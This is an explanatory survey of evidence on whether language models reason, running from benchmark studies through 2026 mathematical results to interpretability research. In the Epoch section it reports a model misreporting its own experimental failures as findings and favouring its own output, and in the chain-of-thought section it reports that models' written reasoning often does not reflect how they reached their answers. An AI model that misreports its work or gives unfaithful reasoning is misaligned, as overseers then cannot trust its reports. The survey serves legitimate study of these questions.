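Scores also varied from one new set to another. Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, although only names and numbers had changed. Luck explains much of this. A model with a 79% chance of getting each question right would typically score about four points above or below its average on a set of 100, and Gemma2-9B's scores varied by about three. The team also reports an objection by Ivanova and colleagues, who used a different statistical test and found that the drop from old questions to new was not significant. But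 the variation still shows that Gemma2-9B got some templates right in one set and wrong in another, since its score would not have varied if it had fully mastered 79 of them and none of the others.

Harder versions separated the models more clearly. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. A harder version adds a third rate, $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and a 25% discount on bills above $10. The call then costs $24 before the discount and $18 after.

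In another version, the team added an irrelevant remark. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant remark |
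|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

A fall from 95% to 63% is too large to be luck. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match questions to similar ones from training and turn phrases into operations without understanding what the phrases mean. Some models did no better even when shown eight worked solutions to the same problem with the remark left out.

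The kiwi problem is not entirely fair, because people expect every detail in a school problem to matter, so a pupil might also subtract the small kiwis. The team did not report how people did on it. People do make mistakes on questions that look easy. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people had low accuracy on some questions about cause and effect. Their answers were moderately consistent when they were asked the same questions again, so the errors were not just lapses of attention.

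In another of the team's examples, Liam buys supplies at stated current prices, and the problem mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. He owes $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. This error is harder to excuse, because no careful reader would make it. Such errors are good evidence that the leading models of 2024 often failed to use the meaning of a sentence, but poor evidence that the limit is permanent. When irrelevant remarks were added to problems, the score of o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, fell by 19 points, compared with 32 for the earlier GPT-4o.

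### The Tower of Hanoi

Another Apple team, which included four of the same researchers, soon gave reasoning models a harder test. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, n disks are stacked by size on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

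To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest possible number of moves, then:

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 7 moves with three disks, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. The method is the same for any number of disks, so a solver who understands it should find ten disks tedious but no harder in principle than three.

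The team had the models write out every move, without running any code, and checked the moves with a simulator. The reasoning models, which included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, began to fail at seven or eight disks, and beyond that their accuracy fell to about zero. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and almost none with nine. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy fell to about zero, the models wrote less intermediate text, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the algorithm made almost no difference.

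Critics replied within days. Some objected, VentureBeat reported, that the models could not print the longest solutions, since a Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. VentureBeat's reporter asked why Apple had not tested people on the same puzzles. Alex Lawsen, an independent researcher, published *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he says Anthropic's Claude Opus mostly wrote. It asks whether tests like Apple's can "distinguish reasoning from typing". According to VentureBeat, it also points out that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles had no solution, yet Apple had marked the models wrong for not solving them. Lawsen and Claude also asked models for a short program to generate the Tower of Hanoi moves, and the models succeeded with far more disks.

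Apple's researchers accepted some of this and, in a revised version, dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. But they had a good answer on output limits. With eight disks, a typical first mistake came at around move 40 of 255, long before a model could have reached its limit.

Occasional slips could also produce a collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its slips are independent, it completes the n-disk puzzle with probability p^(2ⁿ − 1). For p = 0.99, that is 73% with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and about 0.003% with ten. On a graph this looks like a sudden loss of ability, although the model is as accurate on each move as before. Apple's team made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token, and it still collapsed. This rules out random sampling as the cause, but a model can make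 mistakes even when it always picks the likeliest token.

A constant error rate per move does not explain all of the team's results. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It almost always solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves. It did much worse in River Crossing, where actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. With three pairs, the puzzle takes 11 crossings, and the model made only about four before breaking a rule.

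Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles. That would support the sceptics, because someone who works from the rules does not need examples. But the three-pair version is an old puzzle about jealous husbands that appears in many puzzle books. If the model had seen it and failed to recognise it with actors and agents in place of couples, that would also support the sceptics.

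The Apple results show that reasoning models in mid-2025 could not dependably carry out a long procedure, even one they were given. They are weaker evidence that the models did not understand the procedure. The models' success at writing a correct program for the puzzle doesn't settle whether they understood it either, because, as Apple's team points out, the program is so well known that the training data probably included it. The weakness matters less to someone who uses a coding agent, because the agent can write the program and let the computer make the moves.

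Sébastien Bubeck says that newer models no longer have this problem, and told Quanta Magazine that it "would be interesting to revisit those results". Subbarao Kambhampati accepts that newer models get further, but thinks that most of the time they still have not learned the algorithm. He thinks Apple found the models' "inference horizon", his term for the limit on how many steps a model's training has prepared it to follow, and that more examples and better rewards have since raised that limit unevenly.

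Solving ten disks would therefore not settle the argument between them. An unfamiliar puzzle would be more informative, especially if the testers made it longer and longer. The new games of ARC-AGI-3 are closer to that, as is Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that deals players different cards each time, so that nobody can win by reciting a list of moves. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models cannot plan many steps ahead, though a player can survive a poor move in Slay the Spire, whereas a single illegal move spoils a Tower of Hanoi solution.

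### Right answers by the wrong method

A model can also solve a puzzle without finding the rule the puzzle's designers intended. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute tested reasoning models on visual puzzles that resemble analogies. Quanta Magazine reports that the models did very well, but partly through "surface-level 'shortcuts'".

Suppose the intended rule is to keep the tallest shape in a grid and delete the rest, and in every example the tallest shape is also red. A solver that keeps the red shape gets full marks. It fails only when a grid has a tall blue shape and a short red one. People can be misled by the same coincidence, but they usually consider both height and colour as possible rules and can say which one they used.

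The Santa Fe finding is a stronger reason to doubt high scores as evidence than to doubt the models. Finding any rule that fits all the examples takes some reasoning, and the puzzle did not specify which rule was right. But a sceptic can fairly ask to see the rule as well as the answer before crediting a model with the concept being tested. The same goes for a program that passes all its tests, because it may pass for reasons that won't hold for the next customer.

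In a 2025 paper on Potemkin understanding, Mancoridis and colleagues report that GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to use it. They argue that short tests work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of familiar ways. A pupil who can explain a rhyme scheme has probably understood it, so a teacher does not have to ask for many poems to check. If models go wrong in ways that people never do, passing the same test is weaker evidence that they understand.

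Models can explain a concept without being able to use it. This gap is a relevant difference between models and people, so it weakens the argument from parity, which is that people should judge machines as they judge one another. Testers have to check explanation and use separately, at least for models of that generation.

### New mathematics

Contamination and shortcuts are much less of a worry when nobody knows the answer to a question beforehand. In 2026, AI answered many such questions in mathematics.

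In May, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the maximum to grow only slightly faster than n, but the model found arrangements with more such pairs than his conjecture allows.

In early August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) describes two of them. One was the first example of a non-sofic group. Groups are the structures mathematicians use to study symmetry, and a sofic group is one that shufflings of finite sets can approximate. Until then, nobody knew whether non-sofic groups existed. The second problem comes from Ramsey theory. Any six people include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers, and six is the smallest number for which this is true. The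 model proved that with k kinds of relationship instead of two, the number of people needed to guarantee three who all have the same relationship to one another grows faster than exponentially in k. Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, had not necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime.

The Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize, was solved in September. According to De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the proof started a heated dispute over how much credit belonged to human mathematicians. OpenAI released hundreds more results in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is that, apart from some simple exceptions, the zeros of a certain function all lie on one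 line. The positions of those zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed.

These results are the strongest evidence that language models reason. In a 2024 paper on school arithmetic, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple doubted that the models could do so. They defined logical reasoning as a process in which a person or machine uses logical steps to reach a "novel" goal, which excludes memorising solutions or mimicking familiar steps. The models of 2026 meet this definition, because a proof consists of logical steps and a problem that had been open for 80 years is novel.

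Sceptics can still say that the definition is about a process and that a proof is only the product, which the model may have reached by combining fragments of known arguments until something worked. But most of those combinations would be wrong, and a system has to follow the mathematics, or use a program that does, to reject them. Kambhampati and Mitchell both say that ordinary software around a model often guides it and checks its work, and in those cases some of the credit belongs to the software. OpenAI says that its model solved the unit distance problem without such help.

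It is harder to say how general the ability is. Gowers argues that in August language models could not yet have been better than all people at every aspect of mathematics. They are so much faster than people that, if they had been, there would have been a flood of results. There was something of a flood two months later, though he had warned that his post might be out of date within a month.

Gowers examines the idea that models are particularly good at finding counterexamples. Almost all of the most famous problems they had solved by August were settled by a counterexample, including the unit distance conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture (a claim about equations built from polynomials) and the two described above. But it is surprisingly hard to say what counts as a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Logically, this refutes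 the claim that for every number there is a larger odd number that is not the sum of three primes. Yet nobody would call his theorem a counterexample, because the hard part was proving something about every large odd number, not finding one special number.

Gowers also wants to know why counterexamples would suit language models. One possibility is that a search for an example rewards trying many constructions quickly, which is a great strength of the models. Sceptics might welcome that explanation, since fast trial and error seems less like thought. It would not fully account for the results, because a construction also needs a proof that it works, and proving that no finite shufflings can approximate a given group is difficult. AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis also counts against the explanation, because no search for an example could show that the hypothesis holds for all of the infinitely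 many zeros it covers.

The best model at mathematics is not necessarily the best at related tasks such as software engineering. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares models on indexes that combine many tests. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The differences are modest, but they are a reason to be careful about using a model's mathematical ability to predict how well it will build software.

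### Proof and human understanding

Many mathematicians were unhappy about the new proofs, and some of their objections have little to do with whether the models reason. De Toffoli and Duede, who are philosophers as well as mathematicians, argue that people should be able to understand and share a proof. A proof lets readers see for themselves that a theorem is true. In the past, a person who proved a theorem also had to grasp the ideas that made it true, and those ideas then helped other mathematicians. A formal proof spells out every step so that a computer can check it, but it may be correct without giving anyone such ideas. De Toffoli and Duede therefore call the proof of the Riemann hypothesis an empty triumph.

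Computer scientists had a similar argument long before language models. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by discussing its proof, simplifying it and using it in other work. They doubted that people would come to trust formal proofs about computer programs this way, because hardly anyone would want to read them.

Idrissi (2026), a mathematician in Paris who uses language models a good deal in his research, takes a more moderate position in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*. If AI settled a question that had bothered him for years and he still did not see what made the answer true, he would be interested but not satisfied, and he would consider the work unfinished. But he also thinks that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable, even when the proof is ugly. He mentions an argument by Terence Tao, another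 Fields medallist, that solving problems, building theories and training people used to support one another, so that success at one could stand in for the rest, and that AI is now separating them.

These claims are all about what mathematics is for and what people get from a proof. They do not imply that the model failed to reason. A brilliant but inarticulate mathematician can write a proof that nobody follows, and a student can copy out a beautiful one without understanding it. De Toffoli and Duede could be entirely right about the value of the Riemann proof even if the system that found it reasoned better than any person. Someone who is delighted with the proof also need not believe that the machine understood it.

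Idrissi observes that when the models write up mathematics, they spend paragraphs on elementary details and mention the key point only in a passing phrase. In his own use, he has also seen little sign that they can develop a theory over a long stretch or decide which results a paper should be built around. A writer who cannot tell the main idea from the routine steps may not understand why the argument works. But training may have rewarded correct proofs and done little to reward clear ones, so these observations are at best suggestive evidence that the models lack understanding.

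He also warns that the models can write a lot of sensible mathematics around a single mistake, such as an unnoticed extra assumption. He asks other models to look for errors but does not treat their agreement as confirmation, because models tend to make the same mistakes. A proof-checking program catches such errors, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means.

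### Uneven reliability

Systems that solve famous problems still sometimes get easy ones wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tests how dependably models answer questions that most people find simple. The Google team started with failures that people had posted on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. In one, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

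Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. In a sense, it applies the method of GSM-Symbolic to the models of late 2026. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every question in a family correctly on repeated tries, the same five averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

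Given four tries, the top five models succeeded on every family. Their main problem is therefore that they often have the ability but do not use it every time. A lucky guess can also produce a right answer, though, on a question like the one about the mugs. This pattern fits the account by Queloz and Beckmann, in which a model can contain a sound mechanism that does not always control its answer. It fits less well with the view that the models do not understand such questions, because a system without any grasp of them would not be right 97% of the time.

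Pictures were responsible for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text. The exam doesn't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the team kept only original questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Two weeks before the exam appeared, Mollick wrote that the unevenness of the newest models was "no longer about simple errors". That is nearly right for text, but a user who needs a model to read photographs should be more careful.

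A 98% success rate may be excellent or useless, depending on what happens in the other 2% of cases. If someone asks a model to suggest names for a shop, an occasional bad answer does no harm. If a program sends 1,000 photographed receipts to a model and nobody checks the results, about 20 wrong amounts end up in the accounts.

Much professional work lacks the clear answers that easy questions have. Epoch AI tested models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards it sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected all of the work or sent it back for revision.

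Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none met the standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The 17-point gap supports the sceptics' complaint that benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, but not the stronger claim that the models lack intelligence, because most intelligent people could not do the work of a specialist at Epoch either.

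We can learn more from the kinds of mistakes models make than from their scores. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Critics had accused Apple's researchers of a similar mistake a year earlier, so the mistake is not unique to machines. But a careful researcher who saw so many blank answers would normally suspect the experiment first. In November, models also tended to rely on their first attempts and to prefer their own output to better work by people.

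A system that cannot tell when its own work is poor needs someone else to check it, however clever its best work is. This weakness is the most serious evidence against leaving today's models alone with a large project. It supports sceptics' doubts about the models' judgement more than their doubts about reasoning, since the models did better at coding and data analysis than at picking up a style from examples or deciding what mattered. Fable 5.1, for instance, had many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a chart with far too much on it.

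Before the October results, Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 could usually do this well enough on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates it in its daily work.

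## What has been found inside the models

A researcher with a copy of a model can investigate how it reached its answers, which a test score doesn't show. Software can record every number the model computes between receiving a question and answering it. The researcher can also change some of those numbers and run the rest of the computation from there, which nobody can do with a person.

### Probes and interventions

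Millière and Buckner explain the main methods with an example from grammar. A model given "The keys to the cabinet" should predict "are" next, not "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. If it does, perhaps its vectors record somewhere that the subject is plural.

To find out whether a model's vectors contain information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, a researcher runs many sentences through the model and saves the vectors from one layer. She then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell singular subjects from plural ones using only those vectors. If the probe is also right about new sentences, the vectors contain the information, though the model may not use it.

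The researcher therefore removes the information about grammatical number from the vectors, leaves everything else as intact as she can, and lets the model continue. If it now chooses the wrong verb forms, it had been relying on that information. Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022, and their model got worse at matching verbs to subjects.

Interventions can also explain mistakes. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and the probe reads "plural" from its vectors. If shifting the vectors towards "singular" corrects the verb, the model probably followed the grammatical rule but had wrongly represented the subject as plural.

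Probes are easy to over-interpret. Researchers have trained some to detect whether a model treats a statement as true. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on negations of the same statements, the probes did worse than chance. They had apparently learned to recognise something else, such as simple positive sentences like those in Wikipedia.

### A network that learned Othello

Othello is a simple board game, and researchers can always know the true state of the board. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games, with each token naming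 a square. They never showed the network a board or gave it the rules.

After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorising games cannot explain this, because another copy, trained without the roughly one quarter of possible games that start with one particular opening, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

The team then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares, against 26% when the network was untrained. But these probes were small neural networks themselves, so a sceptic could suspect that they were working out the board instead of reading it from the model. Simpler probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*,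 found that these did badly because Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than its colour. A simple probe that used this distinction classified about 99.6% of squares correctly.

Li's team changed the network's record of one square partway through its computation, for instance from white to black. This changes the set of legal moves. If the edit had had no effect, the network's predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors per position, but they averaged only 0.12. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, so those predictions could not have come from a game memorized in training.

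The way the network works out the board is less impressive. Millière and Buckner report that later researchers concluded it uses a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules whose results the network adds together. For example, when a player puts a disc on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule counts the neighbouring discs in that row as the opponent's. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct it.

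A person who knows Othello applies the same rule for turning discs over everywhere, so sceptics can fairly say that the network has not learned the game as people do. But Nanda and colleagues point out that the network cannot update the board one move at a time, because it has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. Applying many rough rules in parallel may be a sensible way to work out the board in eight steps. Nanda and colleagues also found that late in a game, the network often identifies the legal moves before it has the whole board right. By then most empty squares may be legal moves, so a shortcut could be enough to find them.

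Othello-GPT has an accurate record of the board and uses it to choose moves, which meets a modest definition of a world model. A stricter definition requires a system to use its model to simulate possible futures, and there is no evidence that Othello-GPT does this.

### Two taxi networks

The taxi study by Keyon Vafa's group seemed to show the opposite of the Othello work, because a network gave good directions around Manhattan while its answers implied an impossible map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that legal moves are a weak test of a world model. It describes Connect Four on a grid 1,000 rows high, where players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but more than 99% of its moves are legal.

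The group trained one network only on shortest routes, and it found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time. They trained another on the routes of taxis wandering at random. They then tested the networks with detours, replacing a network's own choice with a random legal turn. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) later looked for maps inside the networks.

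| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random wandering |
|---|---|---|
| Valid trips with no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid trips with detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 99% |
| Valid trips with detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 100% |
| Valid trips with detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 74% |
| Intersections that researchers could read from the network with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 99.6% |

The network trained on wandering has a nearly complete map and uses it. When Beckmann and colleagues changed its record of where the taxi was, it chose the right turn for the new position in 93% of test scenes, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection instead. The network also tracks the direction of the destination. Most of its errors occur on trips much longer than those in training, when the signal for the taxi's position weakens and the network confuses one intersection with another.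 Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of trips without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already excluded such long trips from its version of the test, so that errors would be more likely to reflect a faulty map.

The claim that the map is incoherent holds up much better for the network trained on shortest routes. It navigates very well, but researchers can find hardly any map inside it, and replacing one turn in a hundred makes almost a third of its trips fail. Its smaller size probably doesn't explain this, because a much larger network trained on nearly shortest routes did about as badly.

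The training routes probably matter more. A driver who only takes the fastest route never learns where the other streets lead. Similarly, a network trained on championship Othello games, where players choose good moves, made illegal moves about 5% of the time and failed as soon as testers forced it off its usual path. Much published text may be like championship play, since people tend to leave out their false starts. If so, coding agents have an advantage when their training includes failed attempts and error messages.

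Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about how three people could sit in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but it did not keep consistent track of which arrangements were still possible. When two different sets of clues leave the same arrangements open, a model should accept the same further clues after either set. GPT-4 scored 0.21 out of 1 on a measure of whether a model treats such cases alike.

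### Learning gravity from orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits discovers the law behind them. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, and this was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to 1/r², where r is the distance from the sun. Newton's law also applies to problems beyond Kepler's ellipses.

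Researchers trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it accurately predicted planets' positions, even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further on a few examples of the force on a planet at each point. If the network had already learned something like Newton's law, those few examples should have been enough for it to get the remaining forces right. It got them wrong. The formula that best fitted its answers was nonsense, and it changed depending on which data the researchers used. The network seemed to have learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

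*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, so it could not measure distance accurately enough to calculate gravity.

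Liu and colleagues made three changes. They supplied positions as ordinary numbers, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and limited how far back attention could reach. With a long attention window, the network fitted an ellipse to the planet's whole path and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. With a short window, it developed representations of Newton's forces. Over a short interval, a planet's next position depends only on its current and previous positions, and a network limited to little more than these does not have a long stretch of the path to extend.

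A transformer can learn Newton's physics from orbits, but accurate prediction does not guarantee that it will. The researchers already knew Newton's law when they chose their changes, and someone exploring an unknown law would not know how long to make the window. Language models can read about Newton's law in textbooks, so for them the study is more relevant to subjects that nobody has yet explained in writing.

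### Tracing an answer through a language model

Networks for games and taxis are tiny compared with a commercial language model, in which a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced some of the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. According to Queloz and Beckmann, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the model's computation using units that each tend to stand for one concept, with only a few active at a time. They then calculated how strongly each active unit affected later ones and drew a graph of the path from question to answer. The graph is an approximation, and some of the computation remains unexplained.

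When the model completed "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", units for Dallas activated units for Texas, which combined with units that directed the model to name a capital. The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was working out the answer in two steps while also recalling an association.

Another question was which other symptom to check for in a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, pain in her upper abdomen and slightly abnormal liver tests. The model's answer was visual disturbances. The model reached this answer through units for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the question did not mention. When the researchers suppressed those units, the answer changed to loss of appetite, which fits the model's second-best diagnosis, a problem with the bile ducts.

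The Anthropic team also found that the model planned rhymes in advance, although it produced one token at a time. The model had to write a line that rhymed with one ending in "grab it". Units for "rabbit" were active before it wrote the first word, and the line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those units, the line ended in "habit" instead.

Research reported in 2026 by Feucht and colleagues adds evidence of a more general procedure. They studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answers questions such as "What month is eight months after June?" The model converts June to 6 and adds 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. The researchers had expected it to count around a circle of months, because it has a circular representation of them. The addition happens in a group of just 28 neurons, which also handles weekdays, hours and plain sums. A model that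 only associated questions with similar questions would be unlikely to use the same neurons for months and plain sums.

Other studies show why such a mechanism does not guarantee right answers. One found a circuit, a set of connected parts that do a job together, which checked whether arguments were logically valid. When a valid argument had absurd premises, such as "All apples are vegetations", other parts of the model that responded to the content could outweigh the circuit. In a test on balancing brackets, strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. Models can also score well by using shortcuts. A version of GPT-2 trained to classify film reviews seemed reliable but relied partly on the actors' names. Replacing a name with one that usually appeared in reviews of the opposite kind often reversed the classification.

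It can also be hard to say which mechanism produced an answer. In 2026 Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small circuit that could perform a given task on its own, and found several that had little in common. An inactive circuit therefore doesn't show that a model is guessing, because another circuit may be performing the task.

### Chains of thought as evidence

Several experiments, most of them described by Quanta Magazine, suggest that the steps a reasoning model writes out are a poor guide to how it reaches its answer. Reading those steps may therefore not replace studying the model's internals, though Sébastien Bubeck said of OpenAI's unit distance proof, "You can just go and look at it."

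In 2025 Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory replaced the correct steps in a model's chains of thought with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models can even do better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of words. A 2025 study of leading open reasoning models, from Northeastern University and Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of their steps on mathematics questions had little causal effect on the answers, and that removing half of the steps barely lowered the scores.

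Kambhampati's result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that models reason from what they have written, because a person who used wrong steps on scratch paper would normally get a wrong answer. The dots are easier to explain. Any extra token gives the network more computation to do, and that may happen in the vectors whatever the token is. In the Northeastern and Berkeley result, 40% to 70% of the steps still had more than a minimal effect. Some of the other steps may be checks, which don't change an answer that is already right.

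The written text must matter for some problems, because a long calculation can require more sequential steps than a network can complete in one pass through its layers. Researchers on both sides told Quanta Magazine that results from small open models may not hold for the newest commercial ones. But Pavel Izmailov, who helped build Anthropic's first reasoning models, doubts that the usual training rewards a model for describing its own workings accurately.

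A model may have reasoned its way to an answer even if it describes that reasoning inaccurately. Claude misdescribed how it had added 36 and 59, but the method it had used was a real way of working out the sum. People also misreport how they reach their answers, as Rapaport observes. Most English speakers know to say "a big red bus" and never "a red big bus", but few can explain why, and some would make up a rule.

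With this reply, supporters can still claim that models reason, but they lose some of their evidence. If a model can reason well and still give a false account of how it reached its answer, it may also give a convincing account when it actually took a shortcut.

### Claims that the findings rule out

Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that a network trained only to predict sequences cannot represent the process that produced them. Claude's pre-eclampsia diagnosis shows that language models don't always go straight from the words in a question to words that usually follow them. Kambhampati's hypothesis of approximate retrieval may still describe much of what models do, but it describes Llama's 28-neuron calculator poorly.

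Supporters cannot claim that very accurate prediction proves a network has captured the process that produced the data. Ilya Sutskever's argument from the detective novel depends on a claim of this kind. The orbit network predicted planets well without Newton's law, and the taxi network trained on shortest routes rarely needed a map to predict well. Supporters may be right that such shortcuts fail on more varied text, but that reply needs evidence from inside language models.

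These findings do not affect John Searle's argument, because the man in his locked room could keep a perfect record of an Othello board without knowing that it was a game. The mathematical results of 2026 remain harder for everyone to explain. The detailed tracing so far covers short answers from much smaller models, and no one has traced a long proof through the model that produced it.

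## Whether building software requires understanding

Many people go straight from a view of what language models are to a forecast of what the models will build. In its sceptical form, that step is a short argument:

1. Building good software requires understanding.
2. Language models do not understand.
3. Therefore language models will not build good software.

A forecast needs both premises, but Searle, Bender, Kambhampati and their critics argue about premise 2. Premise 1 is a claim about programming, and neither the Chinese room nor a network's map of Manhattan bears on it.

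| | If good software requires understanding | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| If models understand | They can build it as far as their understanding reaches | They can build it |
| If models do not understand | They can build it only where people supply the understanding | They can build it anyway |

"Can" here means only that a lack of understanding doesn't prevent the models from building software. They might still be too careless or too expensive. A philosopher who is certain that the models understand nothing may expect the same software from them as an engineer who is certain that they understand a great deal, provided both think that building software doesn't require understanding.

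The argument is also valid only if "understanding" means the same thing in both premises. If the word includes having a body and caring how things turn out, premise 2 is easiest to defend, but premise 1 is hardest to believe.

### An app for three housemates

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara ask a coding agent for an app that splits their household bills. Their electricity bill is €100. Dividing by three and rounding gives €33.33 each, or €99.99 in total, so somebody has to pay the remaining cent.

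Then Clara moves out at the end of 15 June. The app could divide the bill in several ways:

| Rule | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who lived there in June pays the same | €33.34 | €33.33 | €33.33 |
| People pay in proportion to the days they lived there | €40.00 | €40.00 | €20.00 |
| Each day's cost falls equally on whoever lived there that day | €41.67 | €41.67 | €16.66 |
| Whoever lives there when the bill arrives pays | €50.00 | €50.00 | €0.00 |

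Every row adds up to €100. The second and third rules both sound like "pay for the days you were here", but Clara's share differs by more than three euros between them. The right rule may also depend on the bill, because she might owe rent until the end of the month whether or not she sleeps there.

### The case that programmers need understanding

The classic defence of premise 1 is Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), which argued that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads and that the program's text is secondary. Naur called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person with a theory of an activity can do it and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

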